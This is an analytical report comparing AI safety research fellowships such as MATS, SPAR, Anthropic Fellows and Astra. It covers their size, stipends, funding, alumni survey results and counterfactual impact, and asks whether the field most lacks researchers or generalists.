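MATS is probably the largest full-time AI safety research fellowship. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) trains more people at once, but they usually participate alongside a job or a degree.

| Program | People | Time | Stipend | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 191 to 207 in the first two of its three 2026 cohorts | Full-time, 10 to 12 weeks | $5,000 a month (autumn 2026) | $23.6 million over two years |
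| SPAR | Well over 500 expected in one 2026 round | Part-time, 5 to 20 hours a week | None as of 2025 | A share of $50 million over two years |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 200 since early 2025 | Full-time, four months | $3,850 a week | Anthropic pays |
| Astra | not found | In person, five months | $8,400 a month | not found |
| Pivotal | not found | Full-time, nine weeks | £6,000 to £8,000 in total | not found |

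Kairos, which runs SPAR, calls it the largest research training program in the field. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its 2026 round and expected to accept at least one applicant in twelve, compared with about one in eighteen for MATS's summer cohort. According to SPAR, many successful participants had no research experience.

The two programs look much closer in size when measured by hours worked. If 500 SPAR participants each work 5 to 20 hours a week, they put in 2,500 to 10,000 hours a week in total, compared with 4,800 for a MATS cohort of 120 working 40 hours a week. MATS also keeps about three-quarters of its fellows for another six months or more, so it may well support more research over a year than SPAR does.

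The full-time program closest in size to MATS is run by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic planned for only 10 to 15 people in the pilot and has since had more than 200. MATS had roughly 290 to 305 fellows in a shorter period, from summer 2025 to summer 2026. Anthropic pays $3,850 a week (Rumage 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), more than twice the $1,600 that MATS offers for winter 2027, although MATS also covers housing and meals.

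Astra is the program most similar to MATS in design. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes five months in Berkeley with a mentor, research management and career support. A listing on the Effective Altruism website, also titled *Astra Fellowship*, mentions a computing budget of about $15,000 a month. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a smaller package, with at least £2,500 for computing, but about 70% of the program's recent fellows also stayed on with funding. Kidd has advised Pivotal since 2024, so it and MATS are not simply competitors.

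ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, had cohorts in winter and summer 2026. One person in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* had already completed MATS and another safety fellowship. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. The dataset has 218 people from MATS, 84 from ERA and 67 from Pivotal, which gives a rough idea of the programs' relative sizes. Of the 647 people, 21.5% had done more than one fellowship. Several programs can therefore count the same person's career as a success, and adding up their results would exaggerate what they achieved together.

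### The Kairos grant

In 2026 Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than twice the size of MATS's two-year grant. The grants don't show how the costs of SPAR and MATS compare, because Kairos also supports university groups, runs workshops and a residency for people who don't do research, and plans an incubator for new organizations. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant. MATS received $20.0 million from the same funder in 2025 alone.

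Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. Most of the project grants to MATS came under that team's focus area. The remark is an example of the informal influence a main funder can have, though it doesn't show that the team also shaped MATS's strategy.

Kairos reported that about 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs. It used an AI agent to search for what past participants were doing, and staff then checked each case, so the count doesn't depend on who answers a survey. The count doesn't show how many of the 80 would have found such jobs anyway, and MATS's figures have the same problem.

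### What former fellows do

MATS has published the most detail about its early cohorts. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they pursue other goals). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

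MATS adds these together to get 78%. But an independent researcher may have a good grant or be between jobs, and the total doesn't distinguish the two. The low response rate matters even more. The true share could range from about 36%, if everyone who ignored the survey had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much.

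About 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

The results of a follow-up of the spring 2024 extension are less flattering. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied to continue, based partly on their mentors' endorsements and the quality of their research plans. About 75% of those accepted published their work in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed or conference papers, but describes it in one place as a share of those who published (about 15 people) and in another as a share of the whole cohort (about 21).

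The career results come from only 18 replies, collected about five months after the extension ended. Of the respondents, 61% worked on AI safety full-time and 22% did some safety-related work. Three had no job or funding, which MATS blamed partly on its own support for people leaving the program. Many fellows had hoped to join one of the companies building the most advanced AI, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One fellow co-founded Decode Research, a safety organization. The fellows had already passed two rounds of selection, so the results suggest that even talented researchers could struggle to find jobs in 2024.

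In its 2026 call for the autumn cohort, MATS counted 527 alumni and more than 200 publications with over 12,300 citations. It said that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. MATS had given the same percentages in an earlier call, for the winter 2026 cohort. Both calls describe people who finished before 2025, so the percentages probably come from a single count. They don't cover the cohorts that the $23.6 million grant paid for.

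The 80% figure may be more reliable than the 2024 survey. At the time of the survey, MATS said it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% comes from that research, it doesn't depend on who chose to reply. But the calls for applicants don't explain the method or define what counts as working in AI safety.

Clay's dataset also gives about 80%, but for alumni of all nine fellowships together. Clay produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment, and described it as directional. People who have left the field are also less likely to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what the field knows about its hiring needs, Żurek (2026) was cautious about the figure for similar reasons. But if it is roughly right, it weakens the case that MATS's 80% reflects something special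 about MATS. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* also reports over 80% for Astra's first cohort.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The unsigned *MATS fellow selection* gives the only detailed account of the replies. Someone at MATS or working for it probably produced this analysis, since it recommends changes to MATS's selection process. But parts of it look machine-written, and it is not safe to treat it as an official MATS report.

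It analyzes 106 of the replies, with only 4 to 20 people per cohort, and warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Its table and text also give different numbers of respondents working for AI safety organizations, so the employment figures are of little use. The answers about how MATS helped are more informative. Thirty-two people cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger resume helps the person who has it, but it may only change which good candidate gets a job.

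### What the grants caused

None of these figures shows how much difference the grants made. MATS rejects the great majority of its applicants, and the people it accepts have good prospects without it. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that committed might well have found another way into the field.

Even if a fellow got a job only because of MATS, the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. The field would then have gained little from the placement, apart from a faster or cheaper search. Finding out would require asking employers about their other candidates, which the alumni surveys don't do.

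In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni what would have happened without the program, and 78% answered that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean only a small chance. A definite speed-up of one to six months was reported by 14%, and one of more than six months by 10%.

The founders' testimony is stronger. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. He told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus thought its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. On an archived alumni page, MATS quotes Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background before the program and went on to co-found the AI testing company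 PRISM Eval.

Founders know their own histories better than an outside evaluator does, and one important organization could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements. But founders can't observe what they would have done without MATS, and gratitude may lead them to give it too much credit. MATS also chose which stories to publish. MATS probably mattered a great deal to a few people, but their stories are little evidence of how much it helps a typical fellow.

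Kidd argues that critics often compare MATS with the wrong alternative. In his view, junior researchers without MATS would apply for their own funding, move to a research hub and email mentors in the hope of a reply. He adds that many rejected applicants were already very capable and still couldn't find anything better. He sees the main aim of MATS as speeding up researchers' development, since training takes a long time and good mentors are scarce. If he is right, rejected applicants should take noticeably longer than similar fellows to reach the same jobs, which MATS could check.

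The cleanest test would be a lottery among qualified applicants, because chance alone would decide who got in. In a 2026 discussion of this idea, Kidd objected that AI is advancing quickly and every cohort matters, so taking weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Mentors are unpaid, and MATS can't make them accept people they don't want. The most important results, such as new organizations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd also gave arguments for a trial, including that MATS may select badly now and could improve with little effort.

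The objection about mentors is a good reason not to randomize a whole cohort, but it applies much less to a lottery for the last few places among people whom a mentor would accept. The harder problem with such a lottery is that it would include too few people. If 80% of those admitted ended up in AI safety, compared with 60% of those turned away, a trial with 60 people in each group would still fail to detect the difference about three times in ten. MATS would therefore need to combine several cohorts.

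MATS could learn a lot without a lottery by comparing past fellows with the applicants who only just missed out. It already has the application records, and public profiles show where many of these people work now. People rejected in 2024 have had two years to find jobs, so MATS could make the comparison now. There is also reason to think the groups are similar, because *MATS fellow selection* reports that application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. However, mentors rated only the applicants who got in, so the ratings can't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

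Such a comparison would provide little information about the very best fellows, who may account for most of MATS's impact. But if MATS grew, it would add applicants near the cut-off, so they are the right people to study when deciding whether to pay for larger cohorts.

According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and published none of them. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable but doubted that one would be easy to find, because judging this work takes expertise in both AI safety and evaluation.

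### Staff for AI companies

Some people who worry about AI risk object that MATS uses charitable money to train staff for the companies creating that risk. A safety researcher at such a company may improve its reputation or make its products easier to sell, and may later move to work that makes its models more powerful.

MATS says its alumni at AI companies mostly work on safety. When a reader of the 2024 survey asked how it counted jobs at these companies, MATS replied that people on safety teams generally chose "alignment/control", though some also chose "capabilities", meaning work on making AI more powerful. One respondent, or 1.4%, was in the capabilities category. MATS had first reported 7%, then removed two people from later cohorts and two who had replied late. Both figures are small, but the survey had a 46% response rate and could have missed people who went into capabilities work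 and didn't want to say so.

This answer won't satisfy someone who thinks that safety teams help their companies race ahead. Counting job titles can't settle that disagreement, which is about what those teams achieve. It would still help to know how many alumni work at these companies, but in its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS gave only a combined figure of more than 200 alumni at employers that include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and a British government institute.

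AI companies can also recruit without MATS. Over 35% of Anthropic's own fellows went on to work full-time at the company. Some MATS alumni at Anthropic would probably have been hired without MATS, so MATS is less responsible for any harm or good they do.

### Are researchers what the field lacks?

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued that the scarcest people in AI safety are now generalists, who run programs, manage staff, recruit, make grants or start organizations. They counted over 20 research fellowships, which would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven programs for non-researchers, which would train around 300. From their own experience and conversations with employers, they reported that a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract five or fewer qualified applicants even when hundreds of people apply.

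They also think that each extra researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top 10%, and that AI may automate research sooner than most other work in the field. They claim only that organizations find generalists harder to hire than researchers, not that generalists matter more. In *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025), Clay had made a similar case against entry programs aimed at researchers.

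Kairos and Constellation had an interest in this conclusion, since they launched a residency for generalists in the same post. Much of their evidence is also anecdotal. But Żurek's review reached a similar view of operations and program jobs. It also found a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, but no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Żurek warned that much of the published information comes from a few sources, including Kidd and MATS, so agreement between reviews may partly reflect the same people's opinions.

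MATS accepted part of the argument when it added its founders' track, and its *Find your fit in AI safety research* calls the bottleneck "increasingly organizational". But most MATS tracks are still for research. If the autumn 2026 cohort was about the usual size, MATS trained roughly one in eight of the year's research fellows.

The argument is weaker against MATS than against less selective programs, because many of its fellows may well be in the top 10%. Some will also become the senior researchers the field needs, though that takes years. The argument is stronger against expanding MATS, since a larger cohort would include lower-ranked applicants and need more mentors, who are already scarce.
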